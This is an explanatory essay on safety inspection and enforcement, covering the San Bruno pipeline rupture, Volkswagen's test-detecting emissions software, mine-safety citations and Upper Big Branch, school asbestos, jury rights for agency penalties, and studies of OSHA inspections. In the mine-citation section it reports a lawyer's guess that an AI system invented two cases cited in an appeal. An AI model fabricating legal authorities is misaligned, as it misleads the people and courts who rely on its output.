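Just after 6 p.m. on 9 September 2010, a gas pipeline ruptured under a residential street in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The blast left a crater 72 feet long and threw out a 28-foot section of pipe, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011). The explosion and fire killed 8 people, seriously injured 10 and destroyed 38 homes. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which owned the pipeline, took about 95 minutes to shut off the gas.

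PG&E had moved this stretch of pipeline in 1956 and built part of it from several short pieces. Makers of such pipe roll a steel plate into a tube and weld the seam along its length from both sides. Some of these pieces had a weld only on the outside, which left much of the wall's thickness unjoined. The fracture began at the root of one of these welds, according to the California Public Utilities Commission (2011), the state regulator.

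Anyone who had looked inside the pieces of pipe before PG&E buried them could have seen the defect. The Los Angeles Times' *San Bruno pipeline explosion* reports that PG&E afterwards relied on its records, which listed the pipe as seamless. An engineer using those records to plan an inspection would have had no reason to look for a bad seam.

Since 2004, federal rules had required companies to identify the threats to pipelines in populated areas and choose suitable ways to assess them. For this line, PG&E chose a method for detecting external corrosion. Engineers take electrical readings above the ground to find places where the pipe's coating may have failed, then dig at some of those places to check. This can work well for corrosion, but it can't detect an incomplete weld on the inside of a pipe, so even perfect work by the inspectors would not have prevented the accident.

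The hydrostatic test, which Congress had required for steamboat boilers in 1852, was available and suitable, but state and federal regulators had exempted older pipelines from pressure testing. The NTSB concluded that a test would probably have revealed the defects, and listed the exemptions as a contributing cause.

A pipeline can operate safely for decades and then fail, because small cracks can grow as the pressure rises and falls. Regulators had assumed that a long record of safe operation showed a pipeline was strong enough, which is reasonable if its defects never change and the pressure never exceeds its past peak. The badly welded pipe at San Bruno held for 54 years. On the evening it failed, electrical work at a control station caused the pressure to rise, but it stayed below the official limit, which PG&E had set without knowing what kind of pipe was in the ground.

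In 2015 California's regulator penalized PG&E $1.6 billion, most of which the company had to spend on safety improvements or return to customers. In August 2016 a federal jury convicted PG&E of five violations of pipeline safety law and of obstructing the NTSB's investigation. The judge fined it $3 million, the most the law allowed, and sentenced it to five years' probation.

In 2011 California ordered its gas companies to pressure-test or replace every transmission line that had no record of a test. The federal government did not publish its rule until October 2019. That rule requires operators to confirm the safe pressure of many older lines in populated areas, by a pressure test, replacement or another approved method. They must finish half of this work by July 2028 and the rest by July 2035, almost 25 years after the explosion. They must also keep traceable and complete records of what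 their pipes are made of, and examine pipes when the records are missing.

### Volkswagen and the car that detected its test

In an American or European emissions test, a technician runs a car on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed, published pattern of speeds. This makes the results easy to compare but also makes the test easy to recognise. Volkswagen's software monitored the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When the readings matched a test, the engine computer turned the emission controls fully on. At other times it reduced them, which let Volkswagen sell cars that used less fuel or needed less maintenance. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs and help form smog.

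Regulators had seen this before, in 1998, when seven makers of truck engines settled claims by the American government that their software had weakened emission controls at motorway speeds. The settlement required measurements on the road, and engineers at West Virginia University developed portable equipment for making them. Regulators nevertheless continued to approve cars mainly on laboratory tests. The European Commission's research centre reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the limits allowed. European governments took years to develop a road test in response, and in the meantime did little to find out why emissions on the road were so high.

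In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired the West Virginia engineers to test three diesel cars in the United States. It expected the cars to be cleaner than European ones because American limits were stricter. The engineers connected their equipment to the exhaust pipes and drove the cars around California. They also drove one to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times the limit, while a BMW generally stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when they were tested on rollers in the California regulator's laboratory.

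This comparison was much stronger evidence than the road readings alone. Hills and traffic can raise any car's emissions, but they do not explain why one diesel car stayed near the limit and another exceeded it thirtyfold. A broken emission control would probably have shown up in the laboratory too.

Even then, Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It recalled cars in December 2014 for a software update, but California's regulator tested updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. When regulators refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an explanation, Volkswagen admitted what it had done, and the Environmental Protection Agency made the case public on 18 September 2015. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide, nearly 600,000 of them in the United States. Researchers at MIT and Harvard estimated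 that the excess emissions from most of the American cars would cause about 60 early deaths. The toll in Europe, where diesel cars were far more common, was probably much higher.

In 2016, Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion buying back cars, compensating owners and reducing pollution in the United States. In 2017, it pleaded guilty to three federal crimes and paid another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. The scandal has cost it more than €30 billion in all.

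Courts are still dealing with the consequences. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. It sentenced one to four and a half years in prison and another to two years and seven months, and gave the other two suspended sentences. In August 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a carmaker cannot avoid paying damages for an illegal device just because a regulator approved the type of car. National courts may reduce the damages to reflect owners' use of their cars, and may cap them at 15 per cent of the price, as long as the compensation remains adequate. In a much larger case that opened in London in October 2025, owners accuse Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and the maker of Peugeot and Citroën of similar cheating. The companies deny it.

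Regulators have changed their tests as well. A week after it exposed Volkswagen, the Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers it would also test cars under other conditions that drivers might reasonably meet, without saying which. The European Union has required road tests with portable equipment for new types of car since September 2017. At first it let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly because portable equipment is less precise and partly to give manufacturers time. Since 2020, the European Commission has also been able to test cars already on sale and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

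### Second methods, real use and records

For faults like those at Davis-Besse and San Bruno, the best remedy is a second method that misses different faults. Suppose two methods each find 60 per cent of faults. Together they still find only 60 per cent if they miss the same faults, but they find 84 per cent if their misses are unrelated, and all of them if each method finds everything the other misses. Ultrasound complements looking at a reactor lid because it can reveal a crack hidden inside a nozzle. A pressure test complements a search for corrosion because it depends on the strength of the pipe, not on what anyone believes about its seam.

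Using a second inspection method has drawbacks. If each method wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound parts, the two together can reject nearly 10 per cent, unless someone rechecks the rejected parts. A pressure test also takes a pipeline out of service, and it reveals only defects that fail during the test. A smaller crack can survive and grow afterwards, so the company still needs other inspections.

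When a product can respond to the test itself, inspectors need to measure it in ordinary use or in conditions its maker cannot predict. Using a different instrument in the same laboratory is not enough. Inspectors should also get the product from customers where they can, since a manufacturer may prepare a special one for the test. Laboratory tests are still useful because they are repeatable, and a large gap between laboratory and road results gives the regulator a reason to demand an explanation, as it did with the two Volkswagens. Road tests can be gamed too, because software might detect the added weight of portable equipment or its effect on the exhaust. Some researchers therefore also use roadside sensors, which measure passing cars without touching them.

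Records are the cheapest of these things to check. A pipeline company can dig up a random sample of its pipes and compare them with its files. A sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error if 5 per cent of the entries are wrong, but only a 45 per cent chance if 1 per cent are wrong, so a clean sample can't rule out rare errors. Companies should therefore also check the records whenever they uncover a pipe for some other reason, which costs almost nothing extra. If they find a wrong entry, they should check other pipes from the same project, because whoever made that error may have made others.

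## Getting faults corrected: citations, penalties and courts

In the nineteenth century, some British boilers stayed in use after insurers had rejected them, because the insurers had no power to shut them down. American mine inspectors can order miners out of a dangerous area, set deadlines for repairs and start penalty cases. Even so, the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia received hundreds of citations before it exploded in 2010. Its owner could keep running a dangerous mine while correcting faults one at a time and disputing the penalties.

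### The path of a citation

An MSHA inspector who believes that an operator has broken a safety rule must issue a citation, which describes the violation and sets a deadline for correcting it. The inspector also judges how negligent the operator was and whether the violation is "significant and substantial", meaning reasonably likely to cause a serious injury or illness. MSHA then proposes a penalty based on the operator's size, record and negligence, how dangerous the violation was, and how quickly the operator fixed it. In 2025 the maximum was $90,649 for an ordinary violation and $332,376 for a "flagrant" one, meaning a known and potentially deadly violation that the operator recklessly or repeatedly failed to deal with.

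The penalty becomes final if the operator does not contest it within 30 days. Contests go to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which is independent of MSHA. A Commission judge holds a hearing and can set a different penalty. The losing side can ask the Commission's members to review the decision, and can then go to a federal appeals court. If the members do not take up the case, the judge's decision becomes final after 40 days.

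This can take years. In April 2023 an MSHA inspector issued a withdrawal order at a mine owned by American Tripoli, according to Kelly (2026) in *MOSenecaManufacturer, LLC v. Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission*. Less than a week later, the company dismissed the miners' representative who had taken part in the inspection. In May 2024 a judge ordered the company to pay $32,500 in penalties and $10,552 in back pay. The company appealed to the Commission, relying on two cases that the Commission could not find. Its lawyer later guessed that an AI system had invented them. The Commission dismissed the appeal in January 2025, and an appeals court dismissed the company's next appeal in August 2026. Even a dispute over a single citation can reach the Commission. Rajkovich and Baker (2026), writing for the Commission in *Secretary of Labor v. The National Lime and Stone Company*, decided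 one that same month about a citation at a lime company's plant.

A mine operator still has to correct a fault while it contests the citation. OSHA's law is weaker here because, if an employer contests a citation in good faith, the deadline for correcting the hazard does not start until the case is over. A machine can therefore stay unguarded throughout the litigation.

The Mine Act also gives inspectors several ways to remove miners from danger before any hearing:

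| Sanction | Trigger | Effect | Can a contest delay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | Any violation | Operator must correct the fault by a deadline | No |
| Penalty | Any violation | Operator must pay | Yes, until the decision is final |
| Order for failure to correct | Operator misses the deadline | Miners leave the affected area | No |
| Order for unwarrantable failure | Two violations within 90 days that involve more than ordinary negligence, the first of them significant and substantial | Miners leave the affected area | No |
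| Imminent danger order | Death or serious harm could occur before anyone can fix the hazard | Miners leave the affected area | No |
| Pattern of violations | Repeated significant and substantial violations | Further violations of this kind bring withdrawal orders | Yes until 2013, not since |

A withdrawal order usually costs a mine more than a penalty because it stops production. But the operator can often fix the particular fault and have miners back at work within hours. Pattern status is meant for mines whose operators correct each fault and then let new ones appear.

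### How contests blocked the strongest sanction

Congress created pattern status in 1977, a year after two explosions at the Scotia mine in Kentucky killed 26 people. Once MSHA notifies a mine that it has a pattern of violations, it issues a withdrawal order if it finds a significant and substantial violation within 90 days, and another for each later one, until an inspection of the whole mine finds none. A mine normally cited for several such violations a week would lose production every week until it changed how it worked.

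MSHA took 13 years to write the rule that put this power into effect, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA's pattern-of-violations program not working*. The rule let MSHA count only violations that were final after every appeal. If a mine received 100 significant and substantial citations in a year and contested 60 of them, MSHA could count only 40 at the end of the year. If each contest took two years, the rest would reflect conditions from two or three years earlier by the time MSHA could count them. Operators also had the most reason to contest the worst violations, because those carried the largest penalties.

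After several fatal accidents in 2006, Congress and MSHA raised penalties, which gave operators more reason to contest them. By 2009 operators were contesting roughly a quarter of all violations, up from well under a tenth in 2005. By early 2010 about 16,000 cases were waiting at the Commission. Each new contest lengthened the wait for the others, which made contesting even more attractive to operators who wanted to stay off the pattern list.

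MSHA added obstacles of its own to putting a mine on pattern status. It first sent a warning and gave the operator 90 days to improve, so a temporary improvement was enough to escape. The audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2010) found that MSHA's screening criteria, introduced in 2007, were too complex and had no good rationale, and that MSHA had limited how many mines it would monitor for a potential pattern. In *MSHA's 10-day Response to OIG's Alert Memorandum* (2010), Joseph Main, who had taken over as head of MSHA in late 2009, called the process fundamentally flawed and blamed the previous administration.

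According to a statement at a U.S. Senate hearing, MSHA had not put any mine on pattern status in 32 years. Contests were only part of the problem, because MSHA could have rewritten its rule at any time in those years if it had been determined to use the sanction.

### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at Upper Big Branch killed 29 miners in the worst American coal mine disaster in 40 years. MSHA interviewed 269 people and concluded that a cutting machine with worn bits and seven missing water sprays had probably ignited a small amount of methane. This set off a larger pocket of gas and then coal dust, which the company had allowed to build up for weeks or months. Mines spread powdered rock to stop coal dust from burning, but this one had used far too little. The explosion killed miners as far as 5,000 feet from where it started.

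The mine's owner, Massey Energy, argued that a massive inrush of gas had caused the explosion. The investigators rejected this because the path of the flames, the pressures and the limited amount of methane did not fit that explanation.

In the 18 months before the explosion, MSHA inspectors cited 684 violations at the mine, more than one a day, according to an internal review (MSHA 2012). They classified 56 of these as unwarrantable failures, and in fiscal 2009 the mine received more citations and orders for such failures than any other in the country. MSHA proposed more than $1.3 million in penalties, or about $1,900 per violation. The mine produced about 1.2 million tons of coal a year, so the penalties came to roughly 70 cents a ton. Massey contested many of them.

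Massey also hid violations. When inspectors arrived, staff on the surface warned the crews underground, who then fixed or concealed hazards and changed the air flow where the inspectors planned to go. Dispatchers testified that they would face consequences if they didn't pass on the warning. Managers threatened miners who delayed production for safety repairs. MSHA had an anonymous hotline but received no complaints about conditions underground in about four years. The mine had twice as many accidents in 2009 as the company reported.

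The company also kept two sets of books. The law requires operators to record every hazard in an examination book that inspectors and miners can read. Massey recorded some hazards, including the removal of water sprays from the cutting machine, only in its internal production books. Keeping a second book was legal, as an MSHA official explained in Safety+Health's *MSHA*, but Massey broke the law by leaving hazards out of the official one.

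Even the official books should have alarmed MSHA. In the last four months they contained hundreds of entries showing how long hazards had gone uncorrected, and inspectors made little use of them. The internal review found other failures that had nothing to do with concealment:

- Inspectors did not cover the whole mine in each of their six regular inspections. The last one before the disaster left out areas through which the explosion later travelled.
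- Inspectors walked through one airway on four occasions without noticing that it had one row of extra roof supports instead of the required two. Part of its roof later fell and restricted the air flow, which let methane build up.
- Inspectors often judged by eye whether there was enough rock dust, although studies had shown this to be unreliable.
- MSHA had investigated an inrush of methane at the mine in 2004 and recommended precautions. The officials who approved the ventilation plan in 2009 did not know about it.
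- The district office did not send eight violations to headquarters to consider as flagrant. It also failed to investigate in six cases whether managers had knowingly broken the rules.

MSHA blamed many of these failures on inexperience and a lack of staff. Its lead inspectors at the mine had 13 to 52 months of experience at the agency. Specialists and investigators were helping to complete the required regular inspections instead of doing their own jobs, so meeting the fixed number of visits left less time for the investigations most likely to deter managers.

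A computer error also kept the mine off the list of potential pattern violators. MSHA's screening program left out violations that were final but unpaid if the agency had already sent a first demand for payment. Upper Big Branch had eight of these, according to the Department of Labor (2010). Counting them would have led to a warning and a demand to improve within 90 days. Claims Journal's *Computer Error Kept West Virginia Mine from Receiving Safety Warning* (2010) reported that the head of MSHA said the error had not affected the accident because the mine had improved anyway. That claim is hard to reconcile with what investigators later found underground. Still, the warning might not have achieved much, since MSHA had sent the mine one in December 2007 and Massey had reduced violations there long enough to escape further action.

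The internal review found no evidence that MSHA's failures caused the explosion. MSHA employees wrote it, though none had enforcement duties in the district. But an independent panel convened by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health concluded in March 2012 that timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it. The panel's view seems better supported, because the missing roof supports were easy to see and their absence helped the gas build up.

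### Prosecutions and the 2013 rule

Alpha Natural Resources bought Massey in 2011 and in December of that year agreed to pay $209 million to avoid prosecution of the company. According to Monforton, who had served on the state governor's investigation panel, this included $48 million for safety research and $46.5 million for the victims' families. It also covered nearly $11 million in MSHA penalties for the violations its investigators found after the explosion. The agreement left individuals open to prosecution.

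In October 2011 a jury convicted the mine's head of security, Hughie Elbert Stover, of lying to investigators about the warnings. A judge later sentenced him to three years in prison. Gary May, a superintendent, admitted conspiring to obstruct MSHA and received 21 months. Prosecutors eventually charged Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship. In December 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanour, and acquitted him of more serious charges of misleading investors and regulators. He received the maximum sentence of one year in prison and a $250,000 fine, and his appeals failed.

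Stover's sentence was three times as long as Blankenship's because lying to a federal agency is a felony, while a first wilful violation of the Mine Act's safety standards is a misdemeanour. Managers therefore have a stronger reason to avoid lying to inspectors than to run a safe mine.

MSHA used pattern status for the first time in April 2011, at two mines in Kentucky and West Virginia. It also began targeted inspections of troubled mines, where inspectors sometimes took control of the phones so that no one could warn of the inspection. In January 2013 it published a new pattern rule that abolished the preliminary warning and allowed MSHA to count violations as soon as an inspector cites them. MSHA must now review every mine's record at least once a year.

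Mine operators objected that they could be sanctioned over citations that a judge later overturned. This can happen, but a mine needs many violations to qualify for pattern status, so a few overturned citations would rarely change the result. The Mine Act had also always let inspectors remove miners from danger before a hearing. A mine wrongly put on pattern status loses some production, but delaying action at a mine like Upper Big Branch can kill miners.

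The sanction is again unused, as no mine met the criteria in fiscal 2026 for the third year in a row, according to Plant Services' *U.S. Department of Labor finds no mining operations have significant reoccurring violations*. The current head of MSHA sees this as a sign of progress and points out that the injury rate in 2025 was the lowest ever. Operators can also use an online calculator to see how close they are to the limit, which may lead some to improve before they reach it. But one criterion is at least 50 significant and substantial violations in twelve months, and an agency with fewer inspectors will find fewer violations even if conditions in the mines stay the same.

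Delays at the Commission may also grow. In May 2026 the Trump administration fired one of its members, closed its Pittsburgh office and dismissed dozens of staff, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026). The Commission was also due to lose its quorum in August. Its judges can still decide cases without a quorum, but their decisions become final without review by the members. Delays no longer keep a mine off the pattern list, but they postpone payment of penalties.

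The Labor Department tried to settle with several coal companies over millions of dollars in penalties, but the Commission's judges rejected the settlements. The department then asked a federal appeals court to rule that it did not need the Commission's approval. The court dismissed the request in March 2026 because the Commission had not yet made a final decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Dismisses Labor Secretary's Bid to Scrap Citations* (2026). Requiring the Commission's approval is a useful check because, without it, an agency's leaders could quietly undo what its inspectors had done.

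### Asbestos in schools

American law on asbestos in schools relies on the owner instead. Asbestos fibres can cause cancer decades after someone inhales them, but the material is fairly safe while it is intact. The Asbestos Hazard Emergency Response Act of 1986 therefore lets schools leave it in place, but school districts and non-profit private schools must find it, keep a plan for managing it and repair damage. An accredited inspector must re-examine each building every three years, and someone must check the condition of the asbestos every six months. The school hires or employs these people itself, and must let parents and staff read the plan.

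The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces the law in most states, but it seldom checks whether schools comply. In 2018 its Inspector General reported that EPA had made only 13 per cent of compliance inspections from fiscal 2011 to 2015, while the smaller group of states that had taken over enforcement had made the rest. Five of EPA's ten regional offices inspected schools only after a tip or complaint, and its regions had cut or eliminated the resources for this work. Parents and teachers are unlikely to complain about fibres they cannot see, especially if the school has not done the inspection that would reveal the damage.

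A district with little money is strongly tempted to postpone its inspections. It must pay for the inspection and then for repairing any damage found. If nobody checks, the district can avoid both expenses by skipping the inspection.

The School District of Philadelphia has asbestos in about 300 of its 339 buildings. In June 2025 federal prosecutors charged it with eight criminal counts of failing to make timely inspections, according to 6abc's *Philadelphia's schools accused of failing to properly inspect asbestos in buildings*. The Department of Justice said it was the first American school district to face such charges. PhillyVoice's *Philly school district is first in U.S. to face criminal charges* (2025) reported that the charges covered seven schools between June 2018 and April 2023, while 6abc reported eight schools. Prosecutors said the district had missed inspections due every three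 years at all seven schools and checks due every six months at one of them, according to CBS News. The district's agreement with prosecutors describes asbestos problems at 31 schools and says the district knowingly failed to make repairs, according to WHYY's *Philly schools delayed asbestos inspections and 'knowingly' failed to make repairs*.

The case did not go to trial. Under the agreement, which needed a judge's approval, prosecutors can drop the charges if the district complies with the law for five years under a court-supervised monitor. This makes sense for a public body, because a large fine would come out of the budget that pays for repairs. The 1986 act similarly makes districts spend civil penalties on complying with the law.

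During the five-year investigation, the district raised its yearly budget for environmental management from $10.2 million in fiscal 2021 to $55.7 million in fiscal 2025, according to K-12 Dive. It now says it inspects every building twice a year, and it posts the reports online. The threat of prosecution probably contributed, although newspaper reports and a series of school closures had also put the district under pressure. One prosecution in almost 40 years is a weak deterrent for other districts. If EPA required every district to file the date of each inspection, it could detect overdue ones cheaply, without a visit.

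### Penalties without a jury

The Mine Act and OSHA's law both let an agency impose a penalty without a jury. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases, but in *Atlas Roofing* (1977) the Supreme Court held that the guarantee did not apply to OSHA's penalties. The Court reasoned that Congress had created duties that courts had never enforced before, so it could let an agency decide such cases.

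In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court limited agencies' power to impose penalties without a jury. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had fined the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy $300,000 for fraud in a proceeding before its own judge. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had a right to a jury, because the penalties were meant to punish and because people had long brought fraud claims in ordinary courts. It did not overrule *Atlas Roofing*. It said OSHA's rules resembled a detailed building code and had no such history in ordinary courts.

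Lower courts have since disagreed about how far the ruling goes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026). Some ask whether the agency's claim is essentially a long-established legal claim with a new name. Others ask whether the government has historically decided that kind of dispute without the courts, a test that is harder for a modern safety agency to meet.

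| Ruling | Reason for the penalty | Can the agency impose it without a jury? |
|---|---|---|
| *Axalta*, Third Circuit | Badly packed paint on an aircraft | Yes, the rules are technical |
| *Sligo Creek*, Fourth Circuit | Unsafe nursing home | Yes, the duties are new |
| *Sun Valley*, Third Circuit | Broken promises to farm workers | No, it resembles a contract claim |
| *Texas Tobacco Barn*, Fifth Circuit | Sale of unauthorised vapes | No, it resembles older claims about bad goods |
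| *FCC v. AT&T*, Supreme Court | Misuse of customers' location data | Yes, because nobody has to pay before a jury trial |

The Supreme Court decided the last of these 8–1 on 4 June 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can order a company to pay a penalty but cannot collect it. If the company refuses, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and a jury then hears the case from the beginning. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggests that Congress could copy this model for other agencies, but warns that more companies may now refuse to pay and wait. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* takes the ruling as a sign that the Court will not use *Jarkesy* to dismantle agency enforcement. Its author works for a group that represented supporters of the FCC in the case, and the justices said very little about *Jarkesy*.

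The *Sun Valley* case should settle more. The Labor Department inspected a New Jersey farm that had hired about 96 foreign workers in 2015, and ordered it to pay more than $212,000 in penalties and nearly $370,000 in back wages (Fritze, *Supreme Court takes up appeal from Trump administration over living conditions*, 2026). The farm argues that only a court could order these payments. The justices seemed divided when they heard the case on 10 November 2026 (KJZZ, *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine*, 2026). The government's lawyer warned that sending every penalty to court would lead to massive under-enforcement. Fritze expects a decision in mid-2027.

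Mine penalties look fairly safe from legal challenge while *Atlas Roofing* stands, because rules on roof supports and rock dust are as technical as a building code. But Justice Sotomayor pointed out in her *Jarkesy* dissent that the bodies that hear mine and workplace safety cases are among those that can impose penalties only in-house, not through the courts. If the Court took that power away, MSHA inspectors could still write citations, but nobody could make operators pay until Congress changed the law.

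Requiring a jury would change which violations are worth an inspector's time. The penalty in *Axalta* was $1,900 (Third Circuit, 2025), about the same as the average proposed penalty at Upper Big Branch. A jury trial costs far more, so government lawyers would pursue the largest cases and drop most of the others. Operators would learn that ordinary citations cost them nothing. Inspectors would gather better evidence for the few cases likely to reach court, but they would have less reason to record the small, repeated faults that are signs of a badly run mine.

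Withdrawal orders would then matter more, because they do not depend on fines. But the Fifth Circuit ruled in March 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission could not use its own judge even to order the software company Intuit to stop advertising deceptively. A mine operator might try the same argument against a withdrawal order. The government could reply that mine rules are far more specific than a ban on deception, and that miners can't wait for a trial when the roof is about to fall.

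A legislature can avoid most of this uncertainty by letting the agency both impose penalties itself and sue in court. It could also let the accused company choose between the two. When the penalty is small, many companies would probably accept the agency's judge, since a trial would cost them more too.

### Suing the government over a careless inspection

Courts have also considered whether people hurt because of a careless inspection can sue the government. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 makes the United States liable for its employees' negligence if a private person would be liable in similar circumstances. But it exempts "discretionary functions", so that judges do not second-guess policy decisions. Much of an inspector's work falls between following a rule and making policy.

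In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the government. A fire that started in a lavatory had killed more than 120 people on a Boeing 707 near Paris in 1973. The airline argued that the American aviation agency had approved the aircraft even though the lavatory's waste bin did not meet the fire rules. The agency had checked only parts of the design and relied on Boeing to make sure the rest complied. The Court held that deciding how much to check with limited staff, and carrying out the resulting spot-checks, were both discretionary functions.

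Four years later, in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Court held that not everything a regulator does is discretionary. Kevan Berkovitz caught polio as a baby from an oral vaccine. His family said that one federal agency had licensed the vaccine without receiving the required test data, and that another had released a batch that failed the safety standards. The Court let the case go ahead. It first asked whether the employee had a choice. If a law or policy prescribes exactly what to do, an employee who does something else is not exercising discretion. If there was a choice, the exemption applies only when it is the kind that involves public policy.

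The Mine Act requires complete inspections, so an inspector who leaves out part of an underground mine, as happened at Upper Big Branch, breaks a specific duty. It is less clear how a court would treat an inspector who walks past a missing row of roof supports. The government could argue that inspectors have to choose what to look at closely, and the miners could answer that failing to notice something is not a policy choice.

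In *United States v. Olson* (2005), two injured miners claimed that negligent federal inspectors had contributed to an accident in Arizona. An appeals court had allowed the claim because Arizona would hold its own public agencies liable in a similar case. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the statute makes the United States liable where a private person would be, not where a state or city would be. But it told the lower courts to compare the inspectors with a private person, such as someone who volunteers to inspect something and does it carelessly.

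The federal government's liability therefore depends heavily on state law. After two miners died in a fire at West Virginia's Aracoma Alma mine in 2006, their widows sued over MSHA's inspections. A federal appeals court asked West Virginia's highest court whether a private inspector would be liable for a miner's death in those circumstances, and in 2013 the state court ruled that one would. In a state where private inspectors owe miners no duty of care, the federal government would not be liable either.

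Together, *Varig* and *Berkovitz* give an agency a reason to keep its instructions vague. If it writes in its manual that inspectors "must" test the rock dust in every section, each missed test could support a lawsuit. If it writes that they "should consider" testing, it has a much better defence, but its supervisors find it harder to tell whether an inspector has done the job. Legislators can prevent this by putting the most important steps in the statute, where the agency cannot weaken them.

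Liability has less effect on the individual inspector. Federal employees are personally immune from negligence claims over their work, and a general Treasury fund, not the agency's budget, pays most judgments. A private certifier that loses a case like those over the PIP implants pays the damages itself or through its insurer. A government inspector has more to fear from a supervisor rechecking the work, but at Upper Big Branch, supervisors did not notice from the reports that parts of the mine had gone uninspected.

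## Measuring whether inspections reduce harm

Safety agencies usually report how many sites their inspectors visited and how many citations they issued. Neither number shows whether anyone is safer. Suppose 40 of 100 sites have a serious fault. An inspector who finds 30 per cent of such faults will cite 12 sites, and one who finds 60 per cent will cite 24, though the danger is the same in both cases. If citations double, sites may have become more dangerous or inspectors may have got better at finding faults. Similarly, the list of mines with a pattern of violations may be empty because mines are safer or because inspectors are missing violations.

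Back-checks can help estimate how many sites are faulty. If 40 of 100 sites are faulty, an inspector who catches 30% of them will find 12, and one who catches 60% will find 24. If both visit every site without seeing each other's results, and their misses are unrelated, about 7 of the faulty sites will appear on both lists (0.3 × 0.6 × 40). Multiplying 12 by 24 and dividing by 7 gives about 41, close to the true number even though neither inspector found more than 24. The estimate will be too low if both inspectors tend to miss the same faults. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

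### Injuries before and after a visit

Counting injuries comes closer to measuring what inspections are meant to prevent, but it can also mislead. The economist Levine explained in his 2012 testimony to a House subcommittee, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, that many OSHA inspections follow accidents or complaints, so inspected workplaces often have more injuries than others. Someone who simply compared the two groups could conclude that inspections cause injuries.

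Comparing each workplace with its own past tends to make inspections look more effective than they are. Suppose 1,000 identical plants average four serious injuries a year. By chance alone, about 51 of them will have eight or more in any one year, and they will average nearly nine. If OSHA inspects those plants, their injuries will fall by more than half the next year even if the inspections have no effect.

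Inspections can also change how injuries are recorded. Inspectors often find that an employer's injury log is incomplete and require a better one, so reported injuries rise even if real ones do not. In the late 1980s, OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

Researchers can avoid the problems of comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones if workplaces are chosen for inspection at random. Studies without random selection had produced conflicting results for decades. Most found fewer injuries after OSHA inspections, but several older ones found no relation between inspections and injuries.

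### The California study

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, inspected some randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied these inspections in a paper published in Science, which Levine presented to Congress. They paired each of 409 inspected firms, all with a single site and at least 10 employees, with an uninspected firm of similar size in the same industry and region. They counted injuries from workers' compensation insurance claims, because an inspection does not change how employers keep those records.

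Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4 per cent compared with the others, and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent. The published confidence intervals appear to be in logarithms, and converted to percentages they run from about 2 to 16 per cent for injuries and 8 to 40 per cent for costs. The study is good evidence that inspections reduced injuries, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. The reduction lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

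The inspections did no obvious damage to business. By 2006, 4.4 per cent of the inspected firms had disappeared, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others. Employment, payroll and sales did not change significantly either, but the confidence interval for sales ran from a fall of 8.4 per cent to a rise of 8.8 per cent, which is too wide to rule out real harm.

Only the inspected firms in the study were selected at random, so Levine overstated its design in telling Congress that it was a randomised controlled trial, the "gold standard" for evaluation. According to a U.S. Department of Labor review, the researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw, so they had to choose a comparison group from all uninspected firms. This group may have included firms that Cal/OSHA had drawn but its inspectors had decided not to visit. The review rated the evidence as moderate. Still, injuries had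 followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

Levine also estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000 over five years. This estimate uses the 26 per cent fall in costs and a survey in which business executives said each dollar of direct injury costs led to another $2 to $5 of indirect costs. If costs fell by only 9.4 per cent, as the number of injuries did, the estimated savings would be about $36,000 to $71,000.

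### The federal lottery

OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme allowed a better comparison, because researchers could identify both the workplaces that OSHA selected for inspection and those it did not. Each year OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries and listed those with the highest injury rates. Many local offices could not inspect every workplace on their list, so each of these offices entered the number it could inspect, and software selected that many at random. Employers did not know they were on the list until an inspector arrived.

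The trial covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010, according to Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that supported the research. Workplaces drawn for inspection had 3 per cent fewer injuries that caused days off work, averaged over the year of the inspection and the next three. The p-value was 0.07, meaning that if inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 per cent of the time. Researchers usually require 5 per cent or less to call a result statistically significant.

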